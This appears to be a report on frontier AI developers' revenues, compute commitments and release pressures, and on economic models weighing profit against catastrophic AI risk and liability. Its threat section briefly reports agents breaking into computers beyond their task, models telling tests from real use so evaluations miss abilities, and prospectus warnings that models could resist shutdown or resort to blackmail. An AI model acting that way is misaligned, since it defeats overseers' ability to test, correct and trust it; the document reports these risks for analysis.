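# Commercial profit from AI and the security threats it poses

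## The companies, their money and the threats

A handful of private companies train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, sell access to them, and warn that the same models could cause disasters. The industry calls these companies frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters, which the developer sets by training it on very large amounts of data. Training a model and running it for customers both take enormous computing power, or "compute". Whether the pursuit of profit makes an AI disaster less likely, makes up for the danger or adds to it depends partly on what these companies earn, what they owe, and which dangers they have in mind.

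### What they sell, and to whom

OpenAI's best-known product is the chatbot ChatGPT. About 100 million people, or 8.5% of its weekly users, pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI also sells advertising inside ChatGPT and sells businesses AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which sells its Claude models mostly to businesses. Programming accounts for a large share of those businesses' use. Sacra (2026) counts more than 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026 and together brought in 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) cites a Menlo Ventures estimate that Anthropic receives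 55% of what American enterprises spend on language models through APIs, and that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86%. Menlo is an Anthropic investor and relied partly on a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers, so these shares are approximate.

Google is Anthropic's rival, supplier and part-owner. It trains its own models and rents computing capacity to Anthropic. Its stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, according to The Tech Portal. Google can also fund AI research with revenue from search advertising, which neither of the other two companies can do.

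### Revenue and losses

The evidence on Anthropic is much better than the evidence on OpenAI. Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and an amendment of 2 November added results up to the end of September. The rules require an auditor's opinion on the full-year accounts but not on later quarters. The 2026 figures are therefore best treated as the company's own unaudited numbers, though Anthropic is legally liable if they are false.

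OpenAI does not publish its accounts. The figure for its third-quarter revenue comes from an unnamed person who spoke to The Information for *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also relies on an anonymous source. OpenAI declined to comment. In the table below, the figures for earlier quarters come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026) and the losses come from PYMNTS, both of which credit The Information. The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before financing items.

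| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating result | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | about −$1.7bn (by subtraction) | $5.7bn | – |
| Second | $11.6bn | +$0.97bn | $6.7bn | −$10.1bn |
| Third | $17.0bn | −$0.57bn | $10.0bn | −$10.9bn |
| Basis | company filing | company filing | unnamed sources | unnamed source |

The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, as Bloomberg points out, so small differences across the columns mean little. The gap in losses is large, though, with OpenAI losing more than a dollar for every dollar it took in and Anthropic coming close to breaking even.

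EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), dated 4 December, gives a newer figure for OpenAI of about $50 billion in annualized sales, no higher than two months before, and puts quarterly performance nearly 20% below the company's internal projections. EconoTimes names no source. Four times the third-quarter revenue would be $40 billion, so either sales climbed steeply within that quarter or the two figures measure different things. OpenAI has put off a public listing until 2027 and is raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had completed the first $11 billion of that round.

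### Anthropic's accounts and its listing

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and made an operating loss of about $1.26 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026). Its net loss was $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and the recorded value of this debt rose as the company became more valuable.

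Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic blames its small third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive compute bought at short notice, and also cites $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

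Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The base offering raised $81.3 billion, the largest on record. Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026) reports that the banks then used their option to buy more shares, raising the total to about $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion before fees. A private sale to business partners, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, added $26 billion. The offer price valued the company's outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion. The shares fell just below that price within a week but had recovered to $110.76 by 1 December, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026). Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, who hold 50.1% of the general vote, or the trust that elects most of the board.

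Anthropic has promised to spend a much larger sum than this. The 2 November amendment put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and a further amendment eight days later raised the figure to $900.9 billion. According to IBTimes UK, the largest commitments are $161.2 billion to lease equipment from the chip company Broadcom, at least $121.3 billion for Google's cloud, up to $120.5 billion for capacity from SpaceXAI, and at least $110 billion for Amazon's services. About half of the total is due by the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045. Some agreements include termination rights or tie payment to delivery, so the total isn't a fixed debt. It also excludes $150 billion to $175 billion of arrangements without fixed dollar amounts, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

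### Why fixed bills create pressure to release

New computing capacity takes a long time to arrive, so a developer has to order it for customers it hopes to have a year or two later. Anthropic, for example, credits its improved margins in 2026 to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

Anthropic then has to pay even if those customers never come. Reuters reported that Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of the spending or would owe it regardless of use. That estimate was based on an earlier confidential prospectus, which listed a total of at least $518 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) repeats the estimate, which may not apply exactly to the later, larger total.

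Most of Anthropic's revenue has no guaranteed minimum. Usage-based sales made up 79% of it in the first nine months of 2026, and Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers may cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, while Anthropic's commitments for the year to September 2027 alone come to $70.7 billion. The company has begun offering discounts for multi-year deals with a minimum spend, which would narrow this gap.

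Suppose that Anthropic holds back a finished model for two months of extra safety tests, and that customers meanwhile move a tenth of their usage to a rival with something newer. Anthropic took in about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter, so it would lose roughly $570 million in revenue a month, about as much as its operating loss for that whole quarter. It would save little, since it must pay for most of the idle computers anyway. Releasing the model is very profitable at the margin, because the training money is already spent and Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. The tenth is invented for illustration, and the true share could be much smaller or larger, but Anthropic would still lose revenue.

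Legal experts told NPR that the demands of being publicly traded could cloud an AI company's judgment about decisions that might hurt its share price, such as delaying a risky model (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

In the short run, the pressure is probably weaker than the headline commitments suggest, and a delay of a few months would not ruin the company. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sales added about $118 billion before fees. If the payments due between late 2027 and 2030 fall evenly, that is enough to cover the compute bills for about two and a half years with no revenue, leaving aside salaries and other costs. Anthropic also says that customers have wanted more compute than it could supply. While that remains true, a customer who leaves frees capacity for another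 who is waiting, so a delay costs less than the sum above.

A long period without growth might leave Anthropic unable to meet its commitments. The company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet them, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest compute deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. Third-quarter sales were running at $68 billion a year. Anthropic is therefore under more pressure to keep producing models that people will pay more for than to ship any particular model on a particular day. OpenAI is presumably under more immediate strain because it has to cover its losses with investors' money.

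The same pressure also affects research. Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went into training, research and internal use. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the filing to mean that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

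### Cheaper models behind the leaders

Frontier developers also face competition from less advanced open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it without paying the developer for each use. The Chinese company MiniMax released one such model, M4, in early December 2026 and optimised it for Chinese-made chips, according to EconoTimes.

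How far open-weight models lag behind the leaders limits how long a leader can charge a premium. A two-month delay would use up a sixth of the leader's time without an open-weight rival if the lag were twelve months, and a third if it were six. Developers' accounts don't show the actual lag, but they do show falling prices. Cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. OpenAI was also cutting its prices aggressively over those months, so not all of this can be attributed to open-weight competition.

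Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint thinks these are likely to include other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers. To the extent that followers learn in this way, they can't start learning from the leader's new model until it is released, so a delay holds them back too, which favours caution.

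### Four kinds of threat

A security threat, in the sense that matters here, is a risk of large-scale harm from AI. It can arise in four ways.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do harm. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets around the world, as NDTV Profit reports from the filing. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The use of models to build weapons is a more serious worry. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.

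Loss of control means that an AI system takes actions its developers did not authorise and cannot reliably stop. An agent given a harmless task might break into another company's computers because that is a convenient way to finish the task. Incidents of roughly this kind came to light in the summer of 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing before release could miss dangerous abilities.

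Model theft occurs when an outsider obtains a model's trained parameters and can then run it without the developer's safeguards. A spy might take a job at the company under a false name and copy the files. Training a rival model on Claude's answers is different because it doesn't involve taking Claude's parameters.

Military use can cause large-scale harm even when the customer is a lawful government and the model does what its operators ask. For example, an army might use a model to pick targets from surveillance images and strike the wrong building because nobody had time to check.

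### What Anthropic told its investors

In its prospectus, quoted by NPR, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to society" from very advanced AI if companies are careless in building or releasing it. An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or permanently ruins its future. The prospectus lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages, and the first concerns models "taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed". According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic also told investors that models could resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, that state-backed hackers or insiders could access its models, and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

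Companies going public commonly disclose every risk they can think of, the IPO scholar Jay Ritter told CBS News, so the length of the list shouldn't be given much weight. Investors can also sue over what a prospectus leaves out. Mowshowitz, by contrast, finds the mention of existential risk too brief, and thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. They could both be right. Because the law encourages such warnings, they are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but having published one, Anthropic can't later claim that it hadn't thought of the possibility.

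Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, or perhaps the entire insurance industry, could cover.

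## What it would mean for profit to offset a threat

If a catastrophe could cause more damage than the whole insurance industry can pay for, profit can't offset the threat by covering the damage afterwards. It could still offset the threat in two other ways, which are easy to confuse.

### Compensation and prevention

Profit could offset a threat by compensation, where the danger remains but the benefits of AI outweigh it. It could also do so by prevention, where the pursuit of profit reduces the danger itself by funding or rewarding protection.

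Suppose a company sells a model that has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If chemists use the model to find drugs that save many lives, the lives saved may compensate for the danger, but the chance of catastrophe is still 2%. The company's revenue helps prevent a catastrophe if the company spends some of it on guarding the model's parameters and the chance falls to 1%.

Sales, productivity figures and medical discoveries are evidence about whether AI's benefits compensate for its threats. Evidence that the threats are being prevented would be that models have become harder to steal, or that AI agents break out of their test environments less often. Doubled revenue shows that customers value a company's product, but it is no reason to think the product has become safer. Reducing the danger doesn't prove that the benefits outweigh it either, since a company could halve the danger and still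 leave more than the benefits justify.

### How much risk a tenfold gain could justify

Economists have a method for weighing money against the risk of death, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies it to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He starts from the fact that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 of goods and services a year, so a year of life is worth about six times yearly consumption.

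The method also needs an assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with the curvature, γ, of a utility function, which assigns a number to how good life is at each level of consumption. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

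These assumptions are enough for a simple example, which is not in the paper itself. Suppose AI would permanently multiply everyone's consumption by ten, but with a one-off probability δ that it kills everyone first. Set today's consumption at 1 and the utility of being dead at 0. The gamble is worth taking if

(1 − δ) × u(10) ≥ u(1)

and the largest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − u(1)/u(10).

The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is u(c) divided by c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption. At today's level both c and u′(c) equal 1, so u(1) must be 6, which fixes the constant in each utility function.

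| Curvature | Utility function | Utility today | Utility at ten times the consumption | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + ln c | 6 | 8.303 | 28% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6 | 6.900 | 13% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6 | 6.495 | 8% |

In the middle row, for example, 6 divided by 6.9 is 0.87, so people would accept a risk of up to 13%.

More wealth hardly raises these limits once the curvature is 2 or more. With a curvature of 2, utility can never exceed 7, so even unlimited consumption would justify a risk of only 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. If the true risk were 20%, no amount of wealth could compensate for it, and the risk itself would have to fall. Logarithmic utility has no such ceiling, so any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable in exchange for unlimited consumption. Jones finds that implication unappealing and gives more weight to curvatures above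 1.

The example leaves out future generations. They would lose everything in an extinction, and they may become rich even without AI, since growth of 2% a year raises consumption tenfold in about 115 years. People born after that would gain much less from AI than the example assumes, so counting them would lower the acceptable risk.

### Ordinary growth and longer lives

Jones's fuller model accounts for growth without AI. He compares 2% growth a year without AI to 10% with it, where AI again carries a one-off risk of extinction. The largest acceptable risk is then 4.9% with a curvature of 2 and 1.9% with a curvature of 3. Even if AI immediately made consumption infinite, those figures would rise only to 7.1% and 2.6%.

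These limits are close to AI researchers' own estimates of existential risk from AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. With a curvature of 2, a 10% risk would pass the simple test above but fail the one that allows for ordinary growth, so the verdict deserves little weight.

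The answer is just as sensitive to the level of risk. In another version of the model, people choose how many years to run the AI, with 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year. With logarithmic utility, they should run it for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer if they survive but has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If the annual risk is 2%, they should switch it off at once. Another year would then carry a 2% chance of losing a life worth six times consumption, an expected loss equal to 12% of consumption, while raising consumption by only 10%. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

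Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than wealth does. If AI also halved the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk with 10% growth would rise to 29% for a curvature of 2 and 26.5% for a curvature of 3. Most of that risk is acceptable because of the extra years. The model discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the death rate, so a life at a constant standard of living is worth 1/0.02, or 50, years of utility at the old death rate and 1/0.015, or about 67, at the new one. A person could therefore accept a one-in-four chance of losing the longer life and be no worse off.

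The best case for compensation therefore depends on a very optimistic assumption about medicine, that it will halve the death rate and so double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. A developer that earns most of its money from programming tools hasn't shown that it can deliver this. With the same gain in life expectancy and very little discounting of the future, the model implies that even a 90% risk of extinction is acceptable. This seems more like a reason to distrust the model at its extremes than a reason to take the gamble.

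### How much prevention would be worth buying

The 2023 paper mostly takes the risk as given. In the 2025 paper, Jones instead assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much a society should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year.

How much of that to spend depends on what the money can achieve. In the baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, that money could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a year's GDP (the country's total output) would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best share averages 8.1%. In about a third of them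 it is zero, because the risk is very small or the spending achieves too little. The best share would also be zero if the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

None of these figures includes any value for future generations. *Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, similarly argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general.

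The sums are too large for the developers to cover. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate. Spending all of that revenue on safety would cover well under half the amount. Profit could pay for useful prevention on a smaller scale. But Jones's results concern what society should want, and he doesn't argue that companies would choose to spend anywhere near that much.

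The weakest assumption concerns how much each dollar spent on safety reduces risk, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a model around this unknown. In one scenario, a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its usual development path on a delayed schedule while still using spare capacity for safety. The modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even when safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work.

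Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so it isn't a measured risk. The loss to customers is more informative. They lose 13% of the value of five years of service, and all of it in the first two years. A company with high fixed costs would struggle to choose that for the sake of profit, even if society gained from it.

### Why profit measures neither the benefit nor the harm

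A billion dollars in earnings would be poor evidence of how much good or harm Anthropic has done. Most of the gain from an invention goes to people other than the inventor. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the postwar business sector captured about 2.2% of the total benefit from their innovations, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*. Their share starts at about 7% and shrinks over time. At 2.2%, each dollar innovators keep corresponds to about $45 of total benefit.

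This is an average across decades and industries, and AI may differ. The price cuts of 2026 suggest that customers are keeping a good deal of the benefit, but a developer that pulled far ahead of its rivals could charge more and keep a larger share.

Share prices don't show how much society will benefit either. If Anthropic captured 2.2% of the benefits it created, its $1.1 trillion valuation would imply benefits to society of about $50 trillion. But investors could equally expect smaller benefits and a company that keeps more of them. During the internet boom, the shares of "new economy" firms rose in value by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. In Nordhaus's example, this rise could be justified only if the firms captured about 90% of the gains, as NBER explains.

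A company also bears only a small share of the harm it might cause, because its shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. If a life is valued at $10 million, a disaster that killed 110,000 people would cause damage equal to Anthropic's valuation. Its shareholders would lose nothing more if the death toll were higher.

A company can therefore profit from releasing a model that harms society overall. Suppose a new model would bring society $100 billion of benefits and $150 billion of expected harm. A company that captured 2.2% of the benefits and bore 1% of the harm would gain $2.2 billion and lose $1.5 billion. It would earn $0.7 billion from a release that left society $50 billion worse off.

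A company could also hold back a model that it should release. If the expected harm were only $20 billion but the company bore 15% of it, the release would cost the company $3 billion and bring in $2.2 billion, so it would hold back a model worth $80 billion to society. These amounts are invented, but comparing the company's own gains and losses gives the wrong answer whenever its share of the benefit differs enough from its share of the harm.

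The same problem affects spending on prevention. Research that makes AI safer protects people worldwide, including those who never paid for it, so a company that funds it receives only a small part of the benefit. According to a paper from the Australian Treasury (2026), this is partly why too little is invested in reducing extinction risk. The paper also cites the costs that fall on later generations, and predicts that governments as well as markets will spend too little.

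### Whether growth buys safety

Growth could still help prevention indirectly if richer societies choose to buy more safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses this idea to argue that faster technological progress can lower the total risk of extinction, even if new technology is dangerous.

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. The total risk depends on the hazard rate at each level of technology and on how long the world stays at that level. Twenty years at a hazard rate of 0.1% add about 2% to the total, while ten years add about 1%. Moving through a dangerous period faster therefore reduces the total risk, even if the danger rises sooner.

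This helps only if a safer period lies ahead. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think wealth could make the future safer. In a poor society extra consumption is very valuable, so an ideal planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall with growth a Kuznets curve.

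In the paper's illustration, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely if the economy grows by 2% a year and today's hazard is 0.1%. A sudden ten-year leap ahead would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The argument also requires the curvature of utility to be above 1. Otherwise, people keep valuing extra consumption so highly that safety spending never grows fast enough. It must also be possible to reduce the danger without cutting current consumption, by putting all growth in output into safety.

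The acceleration must also apply to every kind of technology, including protective ones. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and speeding up only the dangerous technology can turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe.

This matters a lot for AI companies, which mainly speed up AI. The newsletter post *AI acceleration: the solution to AI risk* cites a later version of the paper to support moving faster, but that conclusion would follow only if AI advanced protection about as quickly as it advanced the danger. It might do so in vaccine research, for example. There is less reason to expect this in the control of AI systems, where the companies are speeding up the dangerous technology itself.

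Whether faster progress reduces total risk also depends on where the risk comes from. If it comes from having a technology, passing through the dangerous period quickly helps. If it comes from developing something new, a faster pace packs the same experiments into less time. Total risk then stays the same if doubling the pace exactly doubles the danger per year, and rises if the danger more than doubles. Good safety policy makes speed more likely to help, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner still call the overall effect ambiguous. Advanced AI probably poses both kinds of risk, and Gan's model includes both.

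The most doubtful condition is that governments respond roughly as the ideal planner would. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that they may not, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*. He also doubts that putting more people to work on these risks would be enough to contain them. He further objects that technology, rather than consumption, drives the danger, but this applies to an earlier draft. In the 2024 version, technology itself raises the hazard.

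Other writers give reasons why the response could fail. Carl Shulman, quoted in a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objects that countries may build dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that an AI system's values could become fixed before people recognise the danger. Wealth that arrived later would then be of little use.

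Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result. In the revised version (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Beyond that rate, faster growth increases total risk. Whether AI would push growth past it is an open question.

Even if all the conditions hold, safety in this model comes from a planner who restricts dangerous technology and moves resources into protection, not from companies' profits. The 2024 paper says explicitly that it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because growth lowers risk partly by bringing about severe regulation sooner. A developer that cites the argument to support faster growth should therefore expect strict rules to come with that growth.

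### Who gains and who bears the risk

All of these models evaluate what would be best for an average person or for society as a whole. In practice, the people who gain most from AI are not the same as the people it endangers, most of whom never agreed to the risk. Shareholders and customers receive much of the benefit, but extinction would also kill people who own no shares and have never used a chatbot.

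If gains are uneven, the acceptable risk in the earlier example differs from person to person. With a curvature of 2, someone whose consumption rises tenfold should accept a risk of up to 13%. Someone whose consumption only doubles should accept no more than 8%, and someone who gains nothing should accept no risk. Average consumption could rise tenfold even if a large number of people gained nothing.

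Even if everyone's consumption rose tenfold, people would still disagree about how much risk to accept. Jones notes that poor people have more reason to gamble on higher living standards than rich people do. With the same utility function, a person who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of up to 26%, while one who consumes twice the average should accept only about 6%. So the gamble might appeal most to the world's poor, but only if they received the gains, and profit gives companies no particular reason to share them.

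Economists often set aside a conflict between winners and losers when the winners gain enough to pay the losers and still be better off. A government can tax the winners afterwards and compensate the losers. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so any compensation would have to come beforehand.

Consent is a separate problem. Estimates of the value of a life often draw on risks that people choose, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay. People can't opt out of the risk from a model that a company trains in another country, even if they are compensated for it.

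It would be unreasonable to require every individual to agree to the risk. Cars and power stations also endanger people who never consented, and few people would ban them for that reason. Delaying AI would also harm people without their consent, because some patients would die before it helped to find a cure. If AI could halve the death rate, there would be a great many such patients.

Societies usually let governments decide which risks to accept, under laws that voters can change. A company that weighs its own profit against the danger has no comparable authority to decide for everyone else. Even an elected government represents only its own citizens, while an AI catastrophe could also kill people in other countries and prevent future generations from being born.

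## Harm that falls on others, and laws that make companies pay for it

A company can endanger people who have no dealings with it, and often it pays nothing for doing so. Economists call the resulting harm an external cost. For example, a factory that dumps waste in a river saves the cost of treating it, while the people downstream lose their fish. Because the factory doesn't have to pay for this damage, it dumps more than it otherwise would.

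AI harms third parties too. Bengio and colleagues explain that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace to its source. One of their examples is AI-generated sexual imagery of people who did not consent to it. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that does not appear in the developer's accounts.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' views, one anonymous expert argues that developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI that automates the whole economy, but nobody could hold them liable if it caused human extinction. Liability is also limited in disasters that leave survivors, because a company can't pay out more than it has.

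### One release decision

Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion expects to make $20 billion of profit by releasing a new model. There is a 0.1% chance that the model will cause $50 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $50 billion. The release makes society worse off on average unless customers and others gain at least $30 billion on top of the company's profit.

Even if a court ordered the company to pay for all the harm, its shareholders could lose only the $1.5 trillion that the company is worth, because limited liability protects their other property. Their expected loss is 0.1% of $1.5 trillion, or $1.5 billion. The company therefore releases the model, expecting to come out $18.5 billion ahead.

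Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages because they exceed everything it owns. In the example, the company leaves 97% of the expected harm out of its calculation. It would go ahead with any chance of catastrophe below about 1.3%, although a profit of $20 billion justifies a chance of only 0.04% when all the harm is counted. A 0.1% chance would deter only a company worth at least $20 trillion.

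Smaller developers have even less to lose. A start-up worth $15 billion would put its expected loss from the same release at $15 million. The problem is therefore worse with a small maker of open-weight models than with OpenAI or Anthropic, although the small maker's models are usually less capable.

Victims would also collect much less than $1.5 trillion. Most of an AI company's market value comes from the profits investors expect in the future, and those profits would disappear after such a disaster. A court could seize only what was left, such as cash and computers. Liability can therefore do more to deter a company than to compensate its victims.

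### When the company is in danger too

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that it can be rational for one actor to release a dangerous AI system, one that might seek power in ways its designers didn't intend, even when the release is very bad for society. He compares this to burning fossil fuels, where the emitter benefits but everyone shares the damage.

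Carlsmith points out that an AI catastrophe could quickly kill the executives who caused it, along with their families, whereas climate change does little harm to the emitter, and only after a long delay. This gives AI executives a reason for caution that polluters lack.

An executive's own risk of dying may not be a strong enough reason for them to hold back the model. Suppose they own 1% of the company in the example, so the release is worth $200 million to them. If they value their own life at $10 billion, a thousand times the usual American figure, a 0.1% chance of dying counts as a cost of $10 million. That is less than they would gain, so they would still release the model. Carlsmith adds that some people knowingly risk death for power, glory or scientific discovery.

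He also warns that small risks add up across many actors. If companies made a hundred releases, each with an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%, even though no single decision would look reckless.

Competition can further weaken the fear of a shared disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that hurts every competitor equally. The risk appears in all of their payoffs and cancels out when they decide how soon to deploy, so a larger catastrophe does not slow them down. This result depends on that symmetry, and a company that thought its own restraint would make the world safer would have more reason to wait.

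Carlsmith doesn't think disaster follows automatically. Drug companies also compete to be first, yet they haven't abandoned safety, possibly because customers, regulators and courts punish companies that do. He cites an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Boeing could survive losses of that size, so it had reason to fear them. It is difficult to create similar pressure to prevent a disaster that would cost far more than the company is worth.

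### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law lets injured people sue whoever harmed them. Under negligence, victims must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

American courts already apply strict liability to activities that are very dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that the law should treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

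A company that had taken reasonable care would release the model under either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, it would owe nothing and expect to keep the full $20 billion. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $1.5 billion of that and keep the remaining $18.5 billion.

Strict liability matters more when the company could pay for the harm. Suppose another model would earn $5 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, which the company is rich enough to pay. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the company would hold the model back under strict liability. Under negligence, a company that had taken reasonable care would release it, because the victims would bear any loss.

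For the larger catastrophe, negligence can do more than strict liability to encourage precautions. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of the $50 trillion disaster from 0.1% to 0.08%, preventing $10 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, it saves the company only $0.3 billion, because the company can lose at most $1.5 trillion. Under negligence, a court that knew about the safeguard would probably find the company careless for leaving it out. Buying it would remove the company's whole expected liability of $1.5 billion, which is more than the safeguard costs.

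Negligence law works only if courts know what a careful developer would do. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on how well AI companies' voluntary safety measures work in the long run, so a judge would have little basis for deciding. Strict liability doesn't require courts to decide whether a developer was careful. It also gives companies a reason to look for precautions that courts don't yet know about, at least when they can afford to pay for the harm.

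Both rules require proof of cause. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help build a biological weapon, the victims would normally have to show that the attack would not have succeeded without it. That would be hard to show if the terrorist might also have used textbooks and two other companies' models. Bengio and colleagues note that harm is hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risks. Responsibility is also divided among the model's developer, the firms that build products on it and the people who use them. If victims could prove their case only a quarter of the time, the expected liability in the example would fall from $1.5 billion to less than $0.4 billion.

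Nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone or destroyed the legal system. To deter such a disaster, the law has to make companies pay for the risk beforehand.

### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil explains that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation. He would therefore make developers pay for that risk after smaller accidents, when courts can still function. If such an accident showed that a developer had also risked a much larger one, he would let courts add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss.

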